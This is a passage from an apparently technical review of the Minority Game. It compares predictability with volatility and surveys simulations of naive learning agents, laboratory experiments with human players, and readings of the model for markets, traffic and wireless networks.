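Whether the crowd lasts depends on the starting scores, even though these agents always use their leading table. In the limit of small α, Heimel and Coolen found that nearly every agent either keeps to one table or changes tables at every update. An agent changes only if the swings in its scores are larger than the lead of one table over the other. If all agents start with a large enough lead for one table, too few of them change to sustain the swings, and σ²/N falls in proportion to α instead of growing like 1/α. The required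 lead is about 0.242, measured as the difference between an agent's two scores divided by N. Simulations with 4,000 agents were consistent with this threshold but could not confirm it, because values of α below 0.0125 required too much computing time.

Marsili and Challet report that the volatility of very fast learners does not depend on the starting scores. This seems to conflict with Heimel and Coolen's result, but Marsili and Challet held the starting value of ΓΔ fixed while raising Γ. The starting lead Δ therefore shrank towards zero, so their fast learners had almost no preference in Heimel and Coolen's sense.

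Marsili and colleagues argue that agents alternate because they ignore their own impact, which makes the table they are not using look better than it is and keeps them switching. This can only be part of the cause, since slow naive agents make the same mistake and do not alternate. Agents must also react so strongly to a small difference in scores that many of them switch at once.

### What H does not register

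Anyone who remembers the last round can predict the alternation. In the example with Γ = 2.5, suppose the outcome was +71. The next one will be about −71, so a newcomer should choose +1, the side that was crowded in the last round. Allowing for her own entry, she gains about 70 per round, while each of the 100 learners loses about 51. If we calculated predictability from the previous outcome as well as the current pattern, it would be about 5,000, nearly all of σ². H is zero because it averages over both the rounds in which +1 wins and those in which −1 wins.

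With patterns, the newcomer has to remember which side won when the current pattern last came up. Challet and Marsili measured how that outcome relates to the next one in games with 64 patterns. Above the critical α, the same side tends to win each time a given pattern appears, and H measures this tendency. Well below it, the winning side tends to switch from one appearance to the next, which H does not measure. Marsili and Challet found the same switching in another simulation, with 301 agents and 16 patterns, by plotting the outcomes of successive rounds with the same pattern against each other.

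If the patterns are real histories, one extra round of memory can be enough. According to Yeung and Zhang, the game then runs through a cycle of 2 × 2^M rounds, in which each history of M rounds appears twice and a different side wins each time. With a memory of one round, for example, the winners could be

−1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, …

Whichever side wins a round, each side wins the next one half of the time, so an agent who remembers one round cannot predict the winner. But after two wins in a row for −1, the next winner is always +1, and every other pair of results also determines the next winner. This explains why Savit and colleagues could predict winners from five rounds of history but not from the four that their agents remembered. In simulations the cycle is less regular, and the longer history only shifts the odds.

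However, *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* reports that the winner after a given pattern still alternates when the patterns are random instead of real histories. The extra round of history is then useless because it has no connection with the current pattern, and only a separate record for each pattern helps.

H = 0 thus means that the current pattern alone does not help to predict the winner. Challet and Marsili concluded from the correlations over time that the outcome can be exploited everywhere except at the critical α. That is true of the fast learners they simulated, but not in general. As the learning rate falls, the alternation disappears. Below the critical α, the only remaining noise then comes from agents choosing between their tables independently, and no record of past rounds can predict it.

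## Do people who play the game end up in an equilibrium?

People who play the game usually do not reach an equilibrium, although groups that stay together get closer to one than they would by tossing coins. In the experiments, each side attracts about the right number of people on average, and in most groups that stay together the numbers vary less than they would with coin tossing. Most people keep switching between the two sides, though a few three-player groups match a Nash equilibrium in their last rounds.

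### Balanced averages and smaller swings

In *Successful strategies in repeated minority games* (Chmura and Pitz, 2006), players in groups of nine chose between two roads 100 times. Each round, every player on the emptier road earned one point. Players in six groups were then told only whether they had been in the minority, while players in six other groups were also told how many had taken each road.

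In *The Minority Game Unpacked*, Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011) used groups of three players, each a team of three people who discussed their choice on camera. Twelve groups played 100 rounds. Half of the groups saw which side had won, and half saw every team's choice.

*The Minority of Three-Game* reports on 108 people who played as individuals for 50 rounds, with new opponents each time. They filled an urn with 100 balls marked X or Y, and the computer drew one, so they could set the probability of each choice to the nearest percentage point. Afterwards they saw what all three players had chosen.

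In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) studied a close relative of the Minority Game in which 18 drivers chose between two unequal roads 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road, and shorter trips earned more. In a pure equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road, 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. In six groups, drivers saw only their own travel time, and in another six they saw the travel times on both roads.

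The volatilities below are calculated from the published figures. For the route game, σ² is four times the variance of the number of drivers on the side road, and the benchmark is the symmetric mixed equilibrium instead of coin tossing.

| Players | What they saw | σ² | Coin-toss level | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 teams, fixed group | winning side | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 teams, fixed group | every team's choice | 2.2 | 3 | 1 |
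| 3 people, new opponents each round | every player's choice | 2.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 people, fixed group | own win or loss | 7.7 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 people, fixed group | numbers on both roads | 4.4 | 9 | 1 |
| 18 drivers, fixed group | own travel time | 12.7 | 15.6 | 0 |
| 18 drivers, fixed group | both travel times | 11.2 | 15.6 | 0 |

The averages were balanced in all four experiments. Among nine players, for example, an average of 4.50 took road A in one treatment and 4.44 in the other. This is weak evidence of coordination, because players who toss coins or switch sides together also produce a balanced average. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* attributes the average attendance of 60 in Arthur's bar to unbiased predictors, not to self-organisation. The route game is a harder test, because its players had to find an uneven split. An average of 5.98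 drivers took the side road in one treatment and 6.06 in the other, closer to the 6 of the pure equilibria than to the 5.72 of the symmetric mixed one.

Players who met new opponents in every round earned an average of 0.254 points per round, close to the 0.25 expected from coin-tossing and below the 0.33 average in a pure equilibrium. We can infer little from this about how individuals chose, because the average payoff in a large population that meets in random groups of three would also be 0.25 if half of the people always chose X and half always chose Y. Only about a quarter of the participants behaved like coin-tossers.

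Players in fixed groups can learn one another's habits. In the first 25 rounds, the groups of three teams had a winner in 73 per cent of rounds, about the same as the 75 per cent expected if each team tossed a coin. In the last 25 rounds, they had a winner in 92 per cent, which corresponds to a σ² of about 1.7.

Bottazzi and Devetag (2004), in *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, also found a "quite remarkable degree of coordination" in fixed groups of five individuals who played 100 rounds. After adjusting for group size, Devetag and colleagues found no significant difference between their teams and individuals in a similar five-player experiment. Playing in teams therefore probably doesn't fully explain the contrast with games in which opponents change.

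Fluctuations do not always die out with more time. In the route game they lasted for all 200 rounds, even though its pure equilibria ought to be easier to maintain than those of the Minority Game, since in them every driver earns the same and would lose by switching.

### Who settles on one side

One of the groups that saw every team's choice came very close to the equilibria described earlier. The last three columns show how often each team chose side B.

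| Rounds | Rounds with a winner | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 68% | 44% | 40% | 44% |
| 26–50 | 96% | 72% | 48% | 16% |
| 51–75 | 100% | 36% | 100% | 0% |
| 76–100 | 100% | 0% | 96% | 60% |

In rounds 51 to 75, team 2 always chose B, team 3 always chose A, and team 1 used both. This is the three-player equilibrium (1, −1, m), so team 1 lost all 25 rounds. In the last 25 rounds, team 1 always chose A and team 3 used both. The group had moved along the ring of equilibria, with a winner in every round.

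Three other groups ended with two teams almost always on opposite sides and a third team switching. But only ten of the 36 teams chose the same side in at least 24 of the last 25 rounds. The other 26 kept using both sides, and a few of their groups still did well. In one group, each team chose B between 52 and 60 per cent of the time, yet 23 of the last 25 rounds had a winner. Three teams choosing by coin toss would do at least as well about 3 per cent of the time, so one such result among twelve groups could be luck.

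Players repeat their last choice more often than they would if they chose at random. Teams that saw only the winning side repeated their last choice in 72 per cent of cases after a win and 69 per cent after a loss. Teams that saw everyone's choices did so in 76 per cent of cases after either result. Bottazzi and Devetag describe many of their subjects as "inertial", and add in the 2002 version of their paper that full information seemed to strengthen this habit. In *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007), players' choices depended more on their own past choices than on past outcomes.

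The recorded discussions confirm that the teams were not trying to choose sides at random. Only 0.6 per cent of their suggestions were to randomise. Nearly 90 per cent concerned the next round alone, and most of the longer plans were to stick to one side. About 4 per cent of the arguments dealt with what other teams might believe.

Like the bonus for the table just used, a simple reluctance to change may bring people closer to an equilibrium without their understanding why. In all twelve groups of the route game, drivers who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Chmura and Pitz found the same in eleven of their twelve groups. This does not prove that switching caused the losses, because players who are doing well also have less reason to switch. (The average numbers of road changes that Chmura and Pitz print for their groups of nine are identical to those for the groups of 18 drivers,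 so at least one set must be wrong.)

About 4.5 of the 18 drivers changed roads in a typical round, compared with 7.8 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Only four drivers in the whole experiment never changed. Selten and colleagues classified 44 per cent of those who did change as direct responders, who tend to change after a bad trip, and 14 per cent as contrary responders, who tend to change after a good one because they expect others to follow. The rest showed no strong tendency.

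These differences make it less likely that everyone will switch at once. Selten and colleagues reproduced their main results with simulated drivers who learned when to use each kind of response and when to stay on one road. Chmura and Pitz (2004, *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour in Congestion Games*) also needed an extended learning model to fit human play in the Minority Game. In earlier simulations, Bottazzi and colleagues found that adding noise to individual decisions improved the collective result but made agents adjust more slowly. People who react unevenly may benefit in the same way.

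### Could players see their own effect?

If the theory applies to people, they should coordinate better when they can see what switching would have earned them. In the nine-player game, a loser can tell that switching would not have helped if she sees that the split was five to four, but not if she learns only that she lost.

Volatility was indeed much lower in the groups that saw these numbers. Their members averaged 40.8 points over 100 rounds, compared with 37.4 in the other groups. (The paper prints 37.89 for the lower average, but its six group results average 37.39.) Coin tossing would yield 36.3 and a pure equilibrium 44.4. Chmura and Pitz suggest a different reason for the improvement, that players who cannot see the numbers change roads to learn about the others. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because players who see the numbers learn about both the others'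 behaviour and their own effect on the outcome.

Seeing both travel times in the route game helps less, because it can lead drivers into the naive mistake. Suppose 13 drivers take the main road and 5 the side road, so the trips take 32 and 27. A driver on the main road might think she could have saved 5 by switching, but her arrival would have lengthened the side-road trip to 30, so she would have saved only 2. Showing both times lowered the variance by only about 12 per cent, while showing the numbers in the nine-player game lowered σ² by about 43 per cent. The smaller reduction fits the theory, but the two games also differ in size, length and payoffs.

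The smaller groups provide less support. In three-team groups, seeing everyone's choices raised the share of rounds with a winner only slightly, from about 82 to 86 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bottazzi and Devetag found no significant improvement with five players either. Devetag and colleagues argue that with three teams, a team's own payoff already reveals how the others split, but this is true only after a win. After a loss, the other two may have been on different sides or both on the loser's side, and switching would have won only in the second case.

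Many people may avoid the naive mistake because of how they learn. *The Minority of Three-Game* compared seven learning models and found that reinforcement learning described about a third of the participants best. In this model, a player adds the payoff she received to the score of the option she used and leaves the other score unchanged. That payoff includes the effect of her own choice, and she doesn't have to guess what the other option would have earned. None of the other six models includes naive scoring of unused options, so the comparison does not show how common the mistake is.

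### One person among 94 computer agents

Laureti, Ruch and colleagues (2003), in *The Interactive Minority Game*, instead placed each human player alone among 94 computer agents. Hundreds of people played online, with the linear payoff −aA. They saw the last 50 values of a price that moved by A in each round, so they could see the size of each majority. The researchers could choose the phase of the game by changing the computer agents' memory.

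In the easiest market, the agents remembered two rounds and their volatility was 7.6 times the coin-toss level. People almost always beat the agents in markets of this kind. People's choices there were noticeably easier to predict from histories one round longer than the agents' memory, and that extra round is needed to detect the regular alternation in the unpredictable phase.

A good player also lowered volatility and raised the agents' average payoff. This agrees with the earlier result that one agent's gain benefits the others. The published example comes from 1,000 rounds played by one of the researchers.

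In two markets in the predictable phase, where σ²/N was about 0.25, people ignored the price history and repeated their previous action about 80 per cent of the time. Most ranked in the lower half of the population, but they did better than players who chose at random. This may be because the computer agents learn to offset a player who favours one side. A player who chooses at random loses 1 per round on average because of her own impact, but one who mostly stays on one side recovers part of this loss when the others lean the other way.

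### Measuring predictability in a short game

Among these studies of human groups, only Bottazzi and Devetag's measured both the losses from poor coordination and how much information past outcomes contain. The 2002 version reports that the groups did better than the symmetric mixed equilibrium on both measures in every treatment. But players in that equilibrium toss coins, so the information measure H is already zero, and no group can have a lower H in the long run.

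In a short game, chance alone makes the outcomes look predictable. Suppose five coin-tossers play 100 rounds with eight possible patterns. Each pattern comes up about 12.5 times, so the measured H is about 5/12.5 = 0.4, although its true value is zero. This error is proportional to σ², so a group with smaller swings would seem less predictable than coin-tossers even if both groups' outcomes were unpredictable. A reliable comparison of H would need far more rounds than people usually play.

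Human groups also have no clear complexity ratio. People can invent a new rule at any time, so they do not have the forced actions that create the predictable phase. In groups of 3 to 18, each person's effect on the outcome is large enough to notice. No one has tested whether people would still allow for their own effect in a crowd of thousands, where it matters just as much in theory but is much harder to see.

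## What does the difference imply for how the model is read?

Researchers have read the Minority Game as a model of an efficient market, of cooperation among selfish agents, of limited rationality, and of traders who take prices as given. The difference between minimising predictability and minimising volatility changes which conclusions each reading supports.

### An efficient market can still be wasteful

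Economists call a market informationally efficient if nobody can profit from public information, because prices already reflect it. The usual argument is that speculators trade on any pattern in prices until it disappears. Marsili and colleagues point out that this argument rests on an unstated assumption that there are infinitely many very sophisticated traders.

In a Minority Game with 64 patterns and two tables per agent, about 190 slow naive agents are enough to bring predictability, H, to zero, and together they lose about 21 per round. With 800 agents, H is still zero, but the total loss is about 370. Judged by predictability alone, the two markets are equally efficient. Marsili and Challet therefore treat "information efficiency", measured by H, and "optimality", measured by the volatility σ², as separate properties. H is also a limited measure of information efficiency, because it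 covers only what the current pattern reveals.

One objection is that σ² measures an imbalance between two groups, not the movement of a price. De Martino and Marsili answer it with a simple market. Each buyer spends one euro, each seller offers shares worth one euro at the last price, and the new price balances the two sides:

new price = old price × (N + A)/(N − A).

When A is small compared with N, the price changes by a fraction of about 2A/N. (The review gives A/N, but the missing factor of 2 does not affect the argument.) With a million agents at α = 1, A is typically about 590, so the price moves by about 0.12 per cent per round. Under this pricing rule, σ² is proportional to the variance of returns.

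The payoff is harder to defend. Someone who buys a share profits only if she later sells it for more, so her gain depends on a future price as well as on today's crowd. De Martino and Marsili derive an approximate version of the minority payoff by assuming that traders expect part of the last price change to reverse. If traders expect the change to continue, the payoff changes sign and the majority does better. The Minority Game therefore describes contrarians, but real markets also contain trend-followers. De Martino and Marsili call it "a rather crude approximation". *Physicists attempt to scale the ivory towers of finance* calls the connection to markets "only metaphorical", but adds that the game hints at problems with the traditional views of efficiency and equilibrium.

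### Traders who can stay out

The agents must play every round even though they lose on average. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* concedes that this makes the unpredictable phase unrealistic, because real speculators would leave a market in which they lose heavily and cannot predict anything. It suggests two changes to the model.

The first is to add "producers", single-table agents who use the market for reasons other than speculation, such as reducing risk. Speculators can exploit the predictability that producers create. If each speculator holds two opposite tables, they profit on average only when there are more than about 1.87 producers per pattern. Producers lose money, but less than they would without speculators, because speculators reduce the biases that producers create.

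The other change lets agents play only when one of their tables has a positive score. The game then stays in the predictable phase, just above the critical point.

De Martino and Marsili describe a later version in which each speculator has one table and compares its score with a fixed reward for staying out. With one producer per pattern, the outcome is barely predictable once there are more than about 4.15 speculators per pattern. Beyond that point, if there is even a small reward for staying out, most additional speculators stay out and volatility remains roughly constant. If speculators instead have a small incentive to trade anyway, they keep joining and volatility rises. The large losses in a crowded, unpredictable market therefore depend on agents having a reason to trade besides speculative profit.

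This version also produces large price jumps, and calm and turbulent periods, like those in real markets. In simulations with 20 speculators per pattern, the probability of a move larger than x fell roughly as x to the power −2.8, within the range of −2 to −4 found in real data. With 200 speculators per pattern, the exponent was −1.4, outside that range. The resemblance also fades in larger populations with the same ratios, and it disappears if agents allow for their own impact. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that real markets work this way.

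Marsili and colleagues defend the assumption that each agent has a few random tables less than any other. They offer one alternative justification, which is that agents might have to choose before they know the pattern, and so pick a device that will act for them. But they prefer not to argue for the behavioural details at all, because they expect the collective results to be statistical and so to hold when those details change. The related models of traffic and private information described below support this expectation for the general picture. Quantitative claims are less robust, since the number of tables alone can determine which phase the game is in.

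### "Cooperation" as a by-product

Challet and Zhang put "cooperation" in the title of their first paper on the game, and much of the early work used the word for volatility below the coin-toss level. De Martino and Marsili still write that agents who do better than random choice are "to some degree cooperating". The word is harmless as a description of the result but misleading as an explanation, because naive agents respond only to predictability and any fall in their losses is a by-product.

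Agents who fully allow for their own impact lower volatility, but each tries only to improve her own payoff. They stop at the first equilibrium they reach, and another may have lower losses. "Optimally" is therefore too strong when Marsili and colleagues write that such agents "cooperate optimally in maximizing global wealth".

In a better comparison, Marsili and Challet see the attempt to exploit predictability as competition, but liken the problem of volatility to a coordination game, in which players gain by fitting their choices together. Naive agents compete successfully, but they coordinate only by accident.

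### What happens when everyone gets more tables

If naive agents were coordinating on purpose, more options should help them. Up to a point they do. An agent adds noise of 1 − G to the outcome, where G is the sum of the squares of the frequencies with which she uses her tables. If she uses only one table, G is 1 and she adds no noise. If she uses ten equally often, G is 0.1 and she adds 0.9, almost as much as someone who tosses a coin. Marsili and colleagues' formula for volatility is then

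σ²/N = H/N + 1 − (the population average of G).

Solving their equations at α = 1 gives the following values for slow learners.

| Tables per agent | H/N, naive agents | σ²/N, naive agents | Lower bound on σ²/N in the stable Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

(The naive volatilities for four or more tables are approximate and assume that agents start without preferences.)

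For naive agents, a third table removes most of the remaining predictability. With four or more, no table is better than another, so agents spread their choices over all of them and their noise grows towards the level that coin tossing would produce. Equilibrium players instead use the extra tables to cancel one another's actions better.

Marsili and colleagues' comparison with the tragedy of the commons fits how naive agents together use up the remaining predictability, but it fits less well once that predictability is gone. In the unpredictable phase with slow learning, an agent's average loss is exactly her own noise, 1 − G, so she herself bears the loss from her extra tables. If she kept only one table and the others adjusted to her, her average loss would fall to zero. She cannot see this from her scores, because all her tables appear equally good.

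### Learning from experience is not the main obstacle

Arthur contrasted deductive players, who reason their way to an answer, with inductive ones, who learn from experience. Marsili and colleagues argue that inductive learning does not explain why the agents fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, since slow inductive learners do reach one if they correct their scores for their own impact.

This comparison is convincing because it changes only the scoring. It does not show that correcting the scores is always enough, since fast learners can still keep switching sides together. De Martino and Marsili also say that the two cases differ in how reliably agents learn. Agents who ignore their impact settle quickly, while those who allow for it may fail to coordinate on an equilibrium.

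The type of learning matters too. Kets shows that the game's learning rule shares many features with the standard models in economics, but its predictions differ considerably from those of most of them. "Bounded rationality" is therefore too broad a label for what the game tests. The agents make one specific, crude mistake. Marsili and colleagues remark that fast learners who keep returning to tables that perform badly as soon as they use them have rationality bounded "below the level of common sense". In the laboratory, many people probably avoid this mistake by staying with their last choice.

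Rational players who reach an equilibrium do not always reduce waste. Joshi, Parker and Bedau (2002), in *Financial Markets can be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria*, studied a simulated stock market in which 25 traders forecast prices with rules that they revise from time to time. They asked how often a trader should revise her rules, given how often the others do. In the only symmetric equilibrium everyone revises often, which encourages trading on price trends, makes prices noisier and leaves all traders poorer than if everyone revised rarely. A trader who revises more often gains at the others' expense, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Learning to play an equilibrium reduces waste in the Minority Game because its payoffs are such that a player who improves her own payoff also helps the others.

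### Taking prices as given

A price-taker acts as if her own trades did not affect the price, and naive agents in the Minority Game do the same. Economists usually consider this assumption harmless in a large market, and Marsili and colleagues note that standard methods for choosing investments and pricing financial products rely on it. In the Minority Game, however, it changes the loss per agent by an amount that does not shrink as the population grows with α fixed.

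De Martino and Marsili describe a second model in which the assumption matters, one with private information. An asset's return depends on which of P states the world is in. Traders don't see the state. Each has a private list that labels every state "up" or "down", and she learns only her label for the current state. She decides how much to invest for each label, and the price is the total investment divided by the number of traders. In this model, H measures how far prices are from the true returns.

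Enough price-takers per state bring H to zero, so the price reveals the state's return even though no trader knows the state. Traders who allow for their own impact reach a Nash equilibrium, in which H stays positive at any fixed ratio of states to traders. They invest almost the same amount under both labels, so less of their private information enters the price.

Price-taking makes prices more informative in the private-information model, just as it makes the outcome less predictable in the Minority Game. Whether it does harm depends on what one wants from the market. The usual justification for price-taking, that one trader is negligible among many, fails in both models because the number of states or patterns grows with the number of traders. If the number of states stays fixed, H in the private-information model approaches zero for both kinds of trader, so the justification holds for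 prices. It still fails for losses in the Minority Game, where naive agents who start without preferences lose far more than agents in the best equilibria.

### Which quantity should a designer watch?

Outside finance, a designer may be able to choose what information people receive and how their devices learn. De Martino and Marsili describe a traffic model on a grid of 200 streets. Each driver has two fixed routes of 50 streets, drawn at random, and learns which is less crowded. H measures how unevenly the average traffic is spread over the streets, and σ² also includes day-to-day fluctuations. If the time to drive along a street is proportional to the number of cars on it, the total travel time is proportional to the sum of the squared loads. The average load is fixed because all routes are equally long, so total travel time increases with σ².

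When there are more than about three drivers per street, drivers who always take the route with the better score spread the average traffic perfectly evenly. A planner who looked only at average loads would see nothing to improve. But the drivers keep changing routes, which makes the fluctuations larger and the total travel time longer than if everyone chose at random. If drivers allow for the traffic they add themselves, each settles on one route and the day-to-day fluctuations disappear.

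The planner can also help without teaching drivers about their own impact. In simulations with 1,024 drivers, σ² fell below the level for random choice when each driver's information about the route she did not take had its own random errors, probably because drivers with different errors no longer switch together. A bulletin that gives everyone the same accurate figures can therefore be worse than slightly inaccurate personal information.

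Engineers have applied the game to wireless networks because many devices share limited capacity and cannot consult one another. In *The Simplex Game*, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2007) let users choose among several access points, where each user's speed is inversely proportional to the number of users on the same point. Users score every table by what it would have earned if they had used it, so their learning lowers the variance directly.

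Mertikopoulos and Moustakas consider 100 users with two tables each and 64 patterns. They report that the number of users on an access point varies most when there are four points, and conclude that performance is worst there. Their formula puts the maximum at five, with four very close. But the average number of users per point falls as points are added, and the typical variation relative to that average keeps growing. In their formula, it rises from 3 per cent with two points to 13 per cent with five and 23 per cent with ten. Speed depends on how crowded a point is relative to the average, so the variance alone is a poor guide to how evenly users are served.

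*Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (Ranadheera, Maghsudi and Hossain, 2016) gives an example in which volatility is not the main concern, although the paper treats low volatility as the sign of good performance. In each round, 31 phones decide whether to run a computing task themselves, which takes 20 milliseconds, or send it to a shared base station. If n phones use the station, each of their tasks takes n milliseconds. After every round the station announces only whether fewer than 20 phones used it. The phones are naive learners with two tables each. In simulations the number using the station stayed near 20, and for almost all memory lengths it fluctuated less than under coin tossing.

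The total delay suggests otherwise. It is n² + 20(31 − n) milliseconds.

| Phones using the station | Total delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 620 |
| 10 | 520 |
| coin toss, 15.5 on average | 558 |
| always 20 | 620 |
| 31 | 961 |

If an average of 20 phones use the station, the total delay is at least 620 milliseconds, even with no fluctuations around that average. The delay would be 620 milliseconds if the station didn't exist. When phones choose by coin toss, the number using the station fluctuates more, but the total delay is shorter because fewer phones use it on average.

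Ranadheera and colleagues count only whether a phone's delay is under 20 milliseconds, and by that measure the best result is 19 phones at the station in every round. Everyone could then predict that using the station wins, but no other phone could benefit from knowing this, because a twentieth would raise the delay to 20 milliseconds for every phone there. A designer who tried to make the outcome unpredictable would spoil this result.

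In the standard Minority Game, the average split between the two options is the best one by symmetry, so σ² measures the whole loss. When the options differ, a designer has to work out the total loss and check whether the average split minimises it before trying to reduce the fluctuations.
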